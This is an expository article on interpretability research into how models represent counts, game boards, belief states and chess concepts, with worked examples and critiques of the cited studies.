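The other disadvantage appears when the model compares the count with the line width. It stores the width at the previous line break, on a similar curve, and an attention head makes the comparison. The head multiplies each vector by a matrix and then takes their dot product, which determines how much attention the current token pays to the line break. If the count i and the width k both lay on straight lines, the dot product would grow with i × k and would do nothing special as i approached k. Suppose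 instead that they lie on circles, with an angle θ between neighbouring numbers, and that the head turns one circle by r steps. The dot product is then

cos(θ(k − i − r))

If the curves were circles, a head with offset r would respond most strongly when r characters remain, whatever the line width. A head with r = 8 would respond equally to character 42 of 50 and character 92 of 100. The real curves are more complicated, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that twist them in this way. A single head is not precise enough, since one responds almost identically when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. The summed outputs of several heads with different offsets distinguish all the relevant distances.

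Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. When these two representations are added together, a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, the researchers found that this boundary would correctly rank a place where a line should break against one where it should not 91 per cent of the time.

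Three interventions support this account:

- Removing the count's dimensions from an early layer had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.
- Replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count, within the six dimensions alone, was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.
- The heads that count characters sometimes attend to the symbols "@@", which can mark a new starting point in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the example disrupted the prediction of a line break, even though the line's length stayed the same. Most of the 180 character pairs that the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly symbols used in code.

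Evidence from other models is more mixed. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested Gemma-2 and Qwen3 models on four other tasks that involve ordered quantities, such as the depth of nested brackets. They found similar curves when the model could read the quantity from the token itself, but higher-dimensional or incoherent representations when it had to combine information from several positions. This complicates a general theory, because Claude 3.5 Haiku combines the lengths of many tokens and still produces a clean curve.

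*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) examined line breaking in another model, whose predictions were off by an average of 13.5 characters. Removing the dimensions of the helix that represented the count had little effect within the normal range of widths, but it increased the error as lines got longer. Training the model to arrange its counts on an idealised helix reduced the average error to 7.3 characters, while using an evenly spaced straight line reduced it to 8.4. The curve seems to help, but most of the benefit in that model came from having a clear count at all.

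### Why a list of features hides the curve

Gurnee and colleagues first saw the character count as ten separate features. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and the next from about 45 to 65. This list is accurate, since the two or three features active at any moment are enough to locate a point on the curve, but it makes the features look like unrelated detectors. If the line width also had ten features, describing how a head compares the two would take a table of 100 interactions, even though the head applies a single twist. The researchers call this extra burden a "complexity tax".

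The researchers still needed the features to find the curve. They first tried probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities and expected each to lie along a straight line. A linear probe can account for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count, so someone who relied on that score would have learned that the model represents the count but missed that the representation is curved.

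Reading examples did not reveal the features' roles either. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could see how they differed only by measuring them on text of known widths. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) found that automatically generated descriptions of such features can fail in openly available models too.

In all of these cases, the models represent familiar quantities in forms people would not have guessed. People have words for a last digit, a rough size and the space left on a line, and even the continuous carry is an ordinary decimal fraction. However, the researchers were again looking mainly for quantities they already understood. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their heuristics in human terms, and the neurons they could not classify showed no clear pattern.

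### Asking the model how it works

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to make 9. But the graph for that conversation contained the same rough-size and last-digit features as before.

The explanation is partly right, since the model does have a step for 6 + 9, but the graph lacks the carried 1 and the exact addition of the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, and learned to do them by a separate process that never required the explanation to match the method.

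*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the general point that a model's explanation is a new computation that begins after the answer exists. That computation may draw on whatever produced the answer, or it may work out a plausible story from the answer alone. Readers cannot tell which happened from the explanation itself. Even when an explanation leaves out something known to have influenced the answer, the model might have used that information in writing the explanation.

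An accurate self-description isn't proof of self-knowledge either. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it was trained to say so. The paper counts a report as introspective only if the model registered its own state internally before putting it into words. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that, in the tests it examined, a simple probe on the vectors for the input text did as well as the model's own reports. A model could therefore pass those tests without special access to its internal state.

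Researchers are also trying to train models to describe their own workings accurately, as in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). But someone still has to check the descriptions against the network, which for 36 + 59 required a second network with 30 million features.

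## Models that track a hidden state in unexpected coordinates

When a model adds 36 and 59, both numbers are in its input. But the next token often depends on something that isn't given in the input, and the model has to infer it from everything that came before. For example, a list of moves in the board game Othello doesn't include the current colour of each disc.

Othello players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting from four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour, so the disc on a square can change colour many times.

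In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares, such as "D3, C5", with no indication that there was a board, and its only task was to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the model had not simply memorised games.

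### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. They concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially non-linear way.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe did slightly better than the non-linear one.

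| Method | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest state | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe works. Suppose the model stores m = 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours" along one direction, and t = 1 for black's turn and −1 for white's along another. A disc is black when m × t = 1, so a linear probe for "black" would need to give high scores to (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and low scores to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is impossible because a linear probe's scores for the first pair must have the same sum as its scores for the second. A non-linear probe can compute the product, so it can recover the colours.

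"Mine" and "yours" suit the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. If a line of squares reads "empty, yours, yours, mine", the empty square is a legal move whoever is playing. A model that used black and white would need one version of this rule for each player. Othello-GPT also has some attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

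Both teams edited the model's internal board to test whether the model uses it. They changed the state of one square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe gave the new state. The predictions then averaged 0.12 errors (legal moves missed plus illegal moves predicted), compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues instead added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer. They averaged 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc.

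Whether a representation counts as linear depends on which quantity the researcher is looking for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call this representation non-linear, but Newton's law uses the squared distance, which the neuron represents linearly.

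*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board. The linear probes for Othello-GPT use 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) showed that these directions can be built from one vector per square and one per state. The state vectors need only two dimensions, one separating empty from occupied squares and the other separating "mine" from "yours".

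In *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), a single model learned ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled square names, and it represented the same board in different coordinates for each game. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03 (1 means identical directions). A single rotation at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way.

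### One board or many local rules

A person would work out the board by replaying the moves one at a time. Othello-GPT can't do this, since a game can have 60 moves and the model has only eight layers. It seems to combine many local rules instead. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron from earlier work that follows one such rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

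Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting each neuron with a decision tree, a flow chart of up to four yes-or-no questions about the game. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern of discs that makes a given move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons' effects are specific to their pattern, but in most positions other parts of the model also support the move.

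Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that Othello models rely on heuristics rather than the board, and they cite the local rules as support. They took models that had learned to predict moves and trained them further to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models had recovered "enough of" the board for their original task.

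Many simple local rules can together compute an accurate board. It is harder to establish whether a model uses its board consistently. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that, in earlier tests, a version trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. The version trained on random games did not have this problem, but it had also seen more than a hundred times as many games, so the difference may come from the amount of data, the style of play or both.

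The random-game version is less reliable near the end of a game. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1 per cent by move 58. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that, from about the middle of the game, the right moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. The model may be using shortcuts then, such as checking which squares are still empty, although editing the board still changes its predictions.

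Tougher tests expose more failures. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested 24 board-game models against opponents that chose moves to expose inconsistencies between the model and the rules. For most of the models, at least one opponent succeeded almost every time.

A model that fails in this way may still have an accurate internal map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a model trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Other researchers had reconstructed a street map from the model's outputs, and it looked nothing like the real one. But Beckmann and colleagues could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations, with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. When they edited the encoded position, the model chose the correct turn for the new intersection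 in 93 per cent of 200 test cases, compared with none without the edit.

The model's mistakes came mainly from superposition, meaning that it represents more than 4,500 intersections along overlapping directions. On long, unfamiliar routes, the signal for the true position weakens until the model can mistake it for another intersection. Strengthening the signal for the true position raised the share of routes with no illegal turns from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Intersections that allow the same turns also have similar directions, so many of the mix-ups are harmless. Vafa and colleagues had treated a similar grouping of Othello boards as a sign that the models were not using the board, but the taxi model has both this kind of grouping and an accurate map.

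### Beliefs as points in a triangle

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly, but in many other sequences even a perfect predictor can only assign a probability to each possible hidden state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this list of probabilities a belief state. They used a mathematical theory of prediction to work out what a model's belief states should look like, and then checked whether the model represented them.

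The main example is a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. It then produces a letter, which is all an observer sees. State 1 produces A with probability 0.85 and B or C with probability 0.075 each. States 2 and 3 follow the same pattern, with B the most likely letter in state 2 and C in state 3.

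Before any letters appear, each state has a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose the next letter is B:

| State | Old belief | After a possible move | Chance of producing B | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.773 | 0.075 | 0.058 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.850 | 0.097 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.075 | 0.009 | 0.052 |

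The third column allows for the process changing state. Multiplying it by the chance of producing B gives the products, and dividing each product by their total gives the new belief. This is Bayes' rule, and for any belief η and letter x it can be written as

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

where T(x) is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state and producing x, and **1** is a column of ones, which makes the denominator a sum.

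Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each letter moves all the points by a fixed rule, which shrinks the whole triangle into a smaller one towards one of the corners. After an A, for example, the probability of state 1 is at least 0.37, whatever it was before. The latest letter places the belief in one of three smaller triangles, which partly overlap but leave a gap in the middle. The letter before that places it in one of three even smaller triangles inside that one, and so on back through the sequence. The pattern of triangles and gaps repeats at ever finer scales, so the set of beliefs is a fractal.

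Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences up to ten letters long. For every possible sequence, they recorded the 64 activations a at the end of the residual stream and calculated the correct belief b. They used linear regression to find the matrix W and constants c that brought W a + c as close as possible to b. When they plotted W a + c for all the sequences, the points formed the fractal.

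The regression could not have created the fractal by itself. It had 195 adjustable numbers to fit 88,572 sequences, and it worked almost as well when the researchers fitted it to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually as the model trained.

Mess3 is a fairly easy test, however. The probability that the next letter is A is about 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state 1, and the probabilities of B and C depend in the same way on the beliefs in states 2 and 3. Any model that predicts Mess3 well must therefore produce the fractal in its output probabilities.

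Stronger evidence comes from another process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer who doesn't know where the pattern starts can have 36 different beliefs. Some of these give the same prediction for the next bit, but distinguishing them is still useful because they give different predictions further ahead. Distances between the model's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). For this process, the researchers could recover the beliefs only by combining activations from all the layers.

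Shai and colleagues did not change any activations, so their experiments don't show that the model uses these beliefs. Othello provides better evidence that a model uses its internal state. But the Othello researchers had to guess which labels would make the board easy to read, and their first guess was wrong. For Mess3, the theory gave the position of every point in advance. Without it, someone who plotted the activations might have seen an intricate pattern without knowing what it meant.

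The theory also gives a reason to expect Othello-GPT to represent the board, since the board determines which moves can follow, but it doesn't predict the "mine" and "yours" coordinates. Giving every possible board its own corner, as the triangle does for three states, would take far more dimensions than the model has. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that any such model must compress its beliefs, but the theory does not yet cover how.

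Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, so nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for a language model to hold. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) addresses this by adding a known process, a hidden variable with eight states that influenced otherwise natural-looking text. A model trained on this text developed a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs. Linear regression could recover them from the model's residual stream, but it did poorly on a comparison model that had not been trained on the altered text.

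*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a way to search large language models for beliefs without knowing the process in advance. The method looks for groups of features whose activations together fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. But features can also form such a shape when each covers a different range of a single quantity, much as the features for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku each cover part of a line. If the best single feature predicts as well as the whole group, the triangle probably does not represent beliefs.

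## Chess concepts that AlphaZero had and grandmasters did not

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they unsurprisingly represent familiar things. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess without seeing any human games, and it plays better than any person. Its network therefore shows which concepts training can produce when people supply only the rules and the results of games.

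AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore sequences of moves and replies, and then picks a move. The network starts with random weights, and the program plays against itself. Gradient descent trains the network to predict the results of these games and the moves that the search preferred. As the network improves, the search gets stronger and produces better games to learn from.

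### Familiar concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human concepts in the network. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complex ones measure how freely the pieces can move or how safe the king is. Many were formulas that programmers had written for Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the researchers added 116 of their own. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 main layers, and repeated this at many stages of the network's training.

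For many concepts, the probes did badly until about 32,000 training steps out of a million. After that, accuracy rose steeply through the early layers and usually levelled off after the tenth. Probes on the raw board or on an untrained network did much worse, so the trained layers made these concepts easier to read. An earlier and longer version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues' *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that a probe accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Accuracy for one concept, whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, kept rising through the whole network. Detecting that threat requires looking a move ahead, and the network apparently does this without the search.

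The researchers also used human concepts to predict the network's estimate of a game's result. Material, the total value of the pieces, became important first, and king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000 training steps. By 128,000 steps, the piece values that best fitted the network's estimates were close to the ones beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing any of these results and described much the same order. He found that the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material poorly, while later versions differed mainly in how well they evaluated attacks on the king.

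Some of what AlphaZero learned varied between training runs and was not a fact about chess in general. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main third moves that experts now consider equally good. Two of four separately trained networks each gave one of these moves a probability of between 86 and 93 per cent, while the other two gave the other move a probability in that range.

Much also remained unexplained. The probes could barely detect a few concepts, most of them about pawns. They could use only a small part of each layer, which may make it harder to detect concepts that depend on many pieces across the board. The levelling-off after layer 10 suggests that the list of human concepts mainly describes the first half of the network. McGrath and colleagues think the later layers are either selecting a move or computing something outside that list.

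McGrath and colleagues therefore tried a method that needs no labels, and broke down each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. Some made sense, such as one in the third layer that counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square, but most of those in later layers did not. This could mean that the network has concepts people lack, but they point out that the method may have used the wrong number of patterns, or that people may need to understand the earlier layers first.

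### Extracting a concept from better and worse play

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so they used AlphaZero's preferences instead of labels. For each position, they paired the line of play that the search chose with one that it rated clearly lower. A concept that explains the choice should be more strongly present along the chosen line.

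They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in a layer's activations. Let z⁺(t) be the activations after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻(t) the activations after t moves of the worse one. The task is then to

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t up to T

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries. Keeping this sum small pushes most entries to zero, so the concept involves few neurons. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition, so in practice the chosen line has to win by some minimum margin.

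Suppose a layer has three neurons and the margin is 1. After one move, the activations are (3, 1, 2) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 3) on the worse one, a difference of (2, 0, −1). After two moves, they are (4, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 2), a difference of (3, −2, 0). The vector (0, −0.5, −1) meets both conditions because its dot product with each difference is 1, but the absolute values of its entries add up to 1.5. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) has dot products of 1 and 1.5, and its entries add up to only 0.5, so it is the solution. The problem is convex, so a computer cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

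A real line of play provides many more conditions. The researchers also added worse lines that branch off after the first move, the second move and so on, so that fewer vectors would fit by accident. When a plan worked by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

The study used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on chess's Elo scale, so it would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. The concepts behind these disagreements should be ones that AlphaZero learned late in training.

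To decide which layers to search, "Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, along with positions from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games covered 7,857. In the layer that produces the move probabilities, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw boards covered almost the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the grandmasters' games.

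The extra directions are weaker evidence of knowledge that people lack than Schut and colleagues suggest. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the comparison shows only which of the network's directions appear in human games, and players may understand ideas that rarely come up in their games. The count for raw boards is also a crude measure of variety, because two collections of positions can cover the same number of directions and still combine the pieces differently.

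### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the vectors represented known concepts or fitted only a single position, so the researchers filtered them. For each vector, they collected other positions, called prototypes, in which it also separated the chosen line from a worse one. For a student, they used the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's preferred move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

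Students trained in this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought them to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play to reach. They also improved more on random positions, so they learned something from the prototypes beyond the concept itself.

This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The paper attributes the figure to the rule for choosing a student, so it does not mean that 97.6 per cent of AlphaZero's late concepts are unteachable.

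The novelty filter asked whether directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct a concept vector better than directions from human games. If uᵢ are the k main directions from one set of games, the reconstruction error is

min over β of ‖v − (β₁u₁ + … + βₖuₖ)‖²

A vector passed if the error was smaller with AlphaZero's directions for every value of k the researchers tried. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than two in every hundred of the original ones. The test was not very demanding, because the vectors came from AlphaZero's own lines of play and could be expected to fit its games better.

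### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each saw a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, the players tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the lines it had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. They didn't tell the players which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were.

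| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 per cent, which is one puzzle in 16, but that player had only 15 puzzles in the final phase. Together, the four players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two.

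Each concept had only four puzzles per phase, so a single answer changes its score by 25 percentage points. Almost half of the total gain came from the player who had solved nothing at first, and anyone with an unusually low first score is likely to do better the second time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, and the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.3 for any such set of results. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

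The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. No grandmaster studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions before the final test, although the researchers had made this comparison with the student networks. The players may have learned only to look for strange, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for unobvious ideas. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

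The players' comments suggest that they learned something more specific. They described one idea as "something new" and one move as useful but "not natural". In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to an ordinary square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour leaves a weakness in front of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen (conventionally worth nine points) for a bishop and a knight (worth six together) and stand better. Without the weakness, White would be lost. This grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept and two of the last four.

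The concept is harder to define. The researchers describe it as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces, but they admit that it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common. Chess players already have names for all of these ingredients. The judgement about when to combine them, and when to ignore the usual rules about material and king safety, seems to be new.

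The study gives modest evidence that new but learnable concepts exist. Strong players found more of AlphaZero's moves in unfamiliar positions after seeing examples, and some of the ideas were new to them. The evidence that they acquired 13 separate concepts is weaker, because only one person tested each concept and nobody checked whether the players could tell puzzles for different concepts apart. The transfer is also incomplete by Freiesleben's test, which requires that someone can communicate effectively about a concept. The players could use the ideas, but neither they nor the researchers could define them precisely.

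The study cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers tested grandmasters only on concepts that they had first taught to another network. That network was an earlier AlphaZero with the same architecture, so it may be able to learn concepts that a person cannot. Not all of the concepts that passed this teaching test were learnable in the time available. The researchers also looked only for directions involving few neurons, and for one concept per plan. A distinction with no human counterpart would either have failed the teaching test or been among the five concepts on which the players did not improve, where the study could not tell it apart from bad luck with the puzzles.

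### When human concepts fade in deeper layers

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, argue that another chess network becomes more alien in later layers. They studied a transformer with 270 million weights and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without search. They used probes to look for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is well placed and hard to drive away). In the early layers, the probes were right up to 85 per cent of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50 to 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

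Lomasov and colleagues also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess were about 1 to 12 percentage points less accurate on these positions. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but the probes may also have learned clues from ordinary chess that are missing from Chess960.

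The fall in accuracy across layers has at least three possible explanations. The network may have used a concept and then dropped it, since the last layers only need to choose a move. It may still represent the concept in a form or place that the probe cannot detect. Or it may have replaced the concept with a distinction that people do not make. Only the third explanation would make the network's representation alien in content. McGrath and colleagues saw the same kind of fall in AlphaZero for threats and for the difference in material, and proposed the first two explanations.

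There are good reasons to doubt the probes. Two of the three types read only the activations at the token that the model uses to rate a move, so they would miss anything stored at the other 78 tokens. The third type reads every token, and could in principle reproduce one of the simpler probes by ignoring those 78. Yet on ordinary chess it scored 12 to 17 percentage points lower than that simpler probe, so it failed to find information that was there. In Othello-GPT, too, a linear probe missed much of the board until researchers changed the labels.

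High accuracy in the early layers does not prove human-like thinking either. Those layers are close to the description of the board, so a probe might piece together a concept from them that the network never uses. Lomasov and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network, which would have helped to rule this out.

For many of the concepts that McGrath and colleagues probed in AlphaZero, accuracy stayed level through the second half of the network, so the deeper layers do not show a general loss of human concepts. Their study used a different network and a different list of concepts, so the results are not directly comparable.

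Lomasov and colleagues also say that the drift happens as a model gets better at chess, but they compared the layers of one finished network, which don't correspond to different levels of playing strength. McGrath and colleagues provide a better test because they compared versions of AlphaZero during training. Most human concepts became easier to read from the network as it improved. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read and then harder, and its score for material became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. That rise and fall resembles a small part of Olah's curve. It could also mean that AlphaZero represents the same threats and pieces as Stockfish but assigns them different values.

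## Two networks that draw the same picture with different internals

For a few small pictures, researchers have pairs of networks that draw the same picture, one with clearer internals than the other. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, made these pairs by taking networks that people had evolved on a website and training new ones by gradient descent to match their pictures. Nobody has such a pair for chess, so when a probe fails on the deeper layers of a chess network, there is no clearer network that plays the same moves to compare it with.

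### One network for one picture

Each of these networks draws a single picture, one pixel at a time. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture shows everything the network does. Each hidden neuron also has an activation at every pixel, so researchers can draw those activations as an image and see how the picture builds up from layer to layer.

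A strip of pixels with two eyes shows how the same picture can have different internals. Let s(t) = max(0, 1 − 4|t|), a spot that is brightest at t = 0 and fades to nothing a quarter of a unit away. Two small networks can draw eyes at −0.5 and 0.5:

- network C: output = s(|x| − 0.5)
- network D: output = s(x − 0.5) + s(x + 0.5)

Networks C and D give the same output for every x. But changing 0.5 to 0.6 in network C moves both eyes outwards, while making the same change to the first 0.5 in network D moves only the right eye.

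Kumar and colleagues call a representation *fractured* when the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, as network D does with the eyes. They call it *entangled* when things that should be independent affect one another, for example if moving an eye also widened the mouth. Their ideal is a *unified factored representation*, which handles each concept once and keeps independent concepts apart. They hypothesise that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, and that such representations may limit how well large models generalise and learn.

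### Breeding pictures without a target

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. In each round, the visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures. The site then made random changes to the networks that drew them, combining the networks if there were several, to produce the next round. The networks started small, and the algorithm occasionally added neurons and connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from.

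Visitors didn't need a goal. If an egg began to look like a teapot, a visitor could start breeding teapots. The ancestors of one well-known picture, a skull, became symmetrical between steps 20 and 36 of their recorded history, then developed something like a face well before any of them looked like a skull.

Kumar and colleagues first tried to make a matching network by using gradient descent on the skull network's irregular wiring, but training got stuck in all three attempts. They then rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same computation, with extra neurons that only pass values along. They gave this layout new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels of the picture. The trained network's picture looked the same as the original. Because the layout can also represent the evolved solution, limited capacity doesn't explain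 why gradient descent didn't find that solution.

### Neurons and single weights

The evolved skull network has only 24 distinct neuron images. Symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has many more distinct images, most of them irregular and full of fine detail. Its images do not become symmetrical in any of the 12 layers before the output.

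The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture.

| Picture | Evolved network | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | One weight changes how far the mouth opens, and another makes the face wink | Changes distort the face and break its symmetry |
| Butterfly | Changes are recognisable and keep the wings symmetrical | Changes often break the symmetry |
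| Apple | One weight swings the stem from side to side | A weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem |

The researchers chose examples that showed both kinds of network at their best, and published the full set. The trained networks were also disorganised when the researchers used standard neurons instead of Picbreeder's unusual mixture, which includes neurons based on sine waves and bell curves.

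The trained network might contain the same features in a different code, since a matrix can re-code a layer without changing what the network computes. But re-coding can't make all of a layer's images symmetrical unless they already were, because the original images are weighted sums of the re-coded ones, and any weighted sum of symmetrical images is symmetrical. A difference in code therefore can't explain all of the asymmetry. This argument does not cover the separation of mouth from eyes, but Kumar and colleagues have some evidence on that too. When they re-coded each layer along the directions in which its activations varied most, the images became only slightly more orderly. When they changed weights along random directions, the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways and the trained one was still distorted.

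### What else differed between the networks

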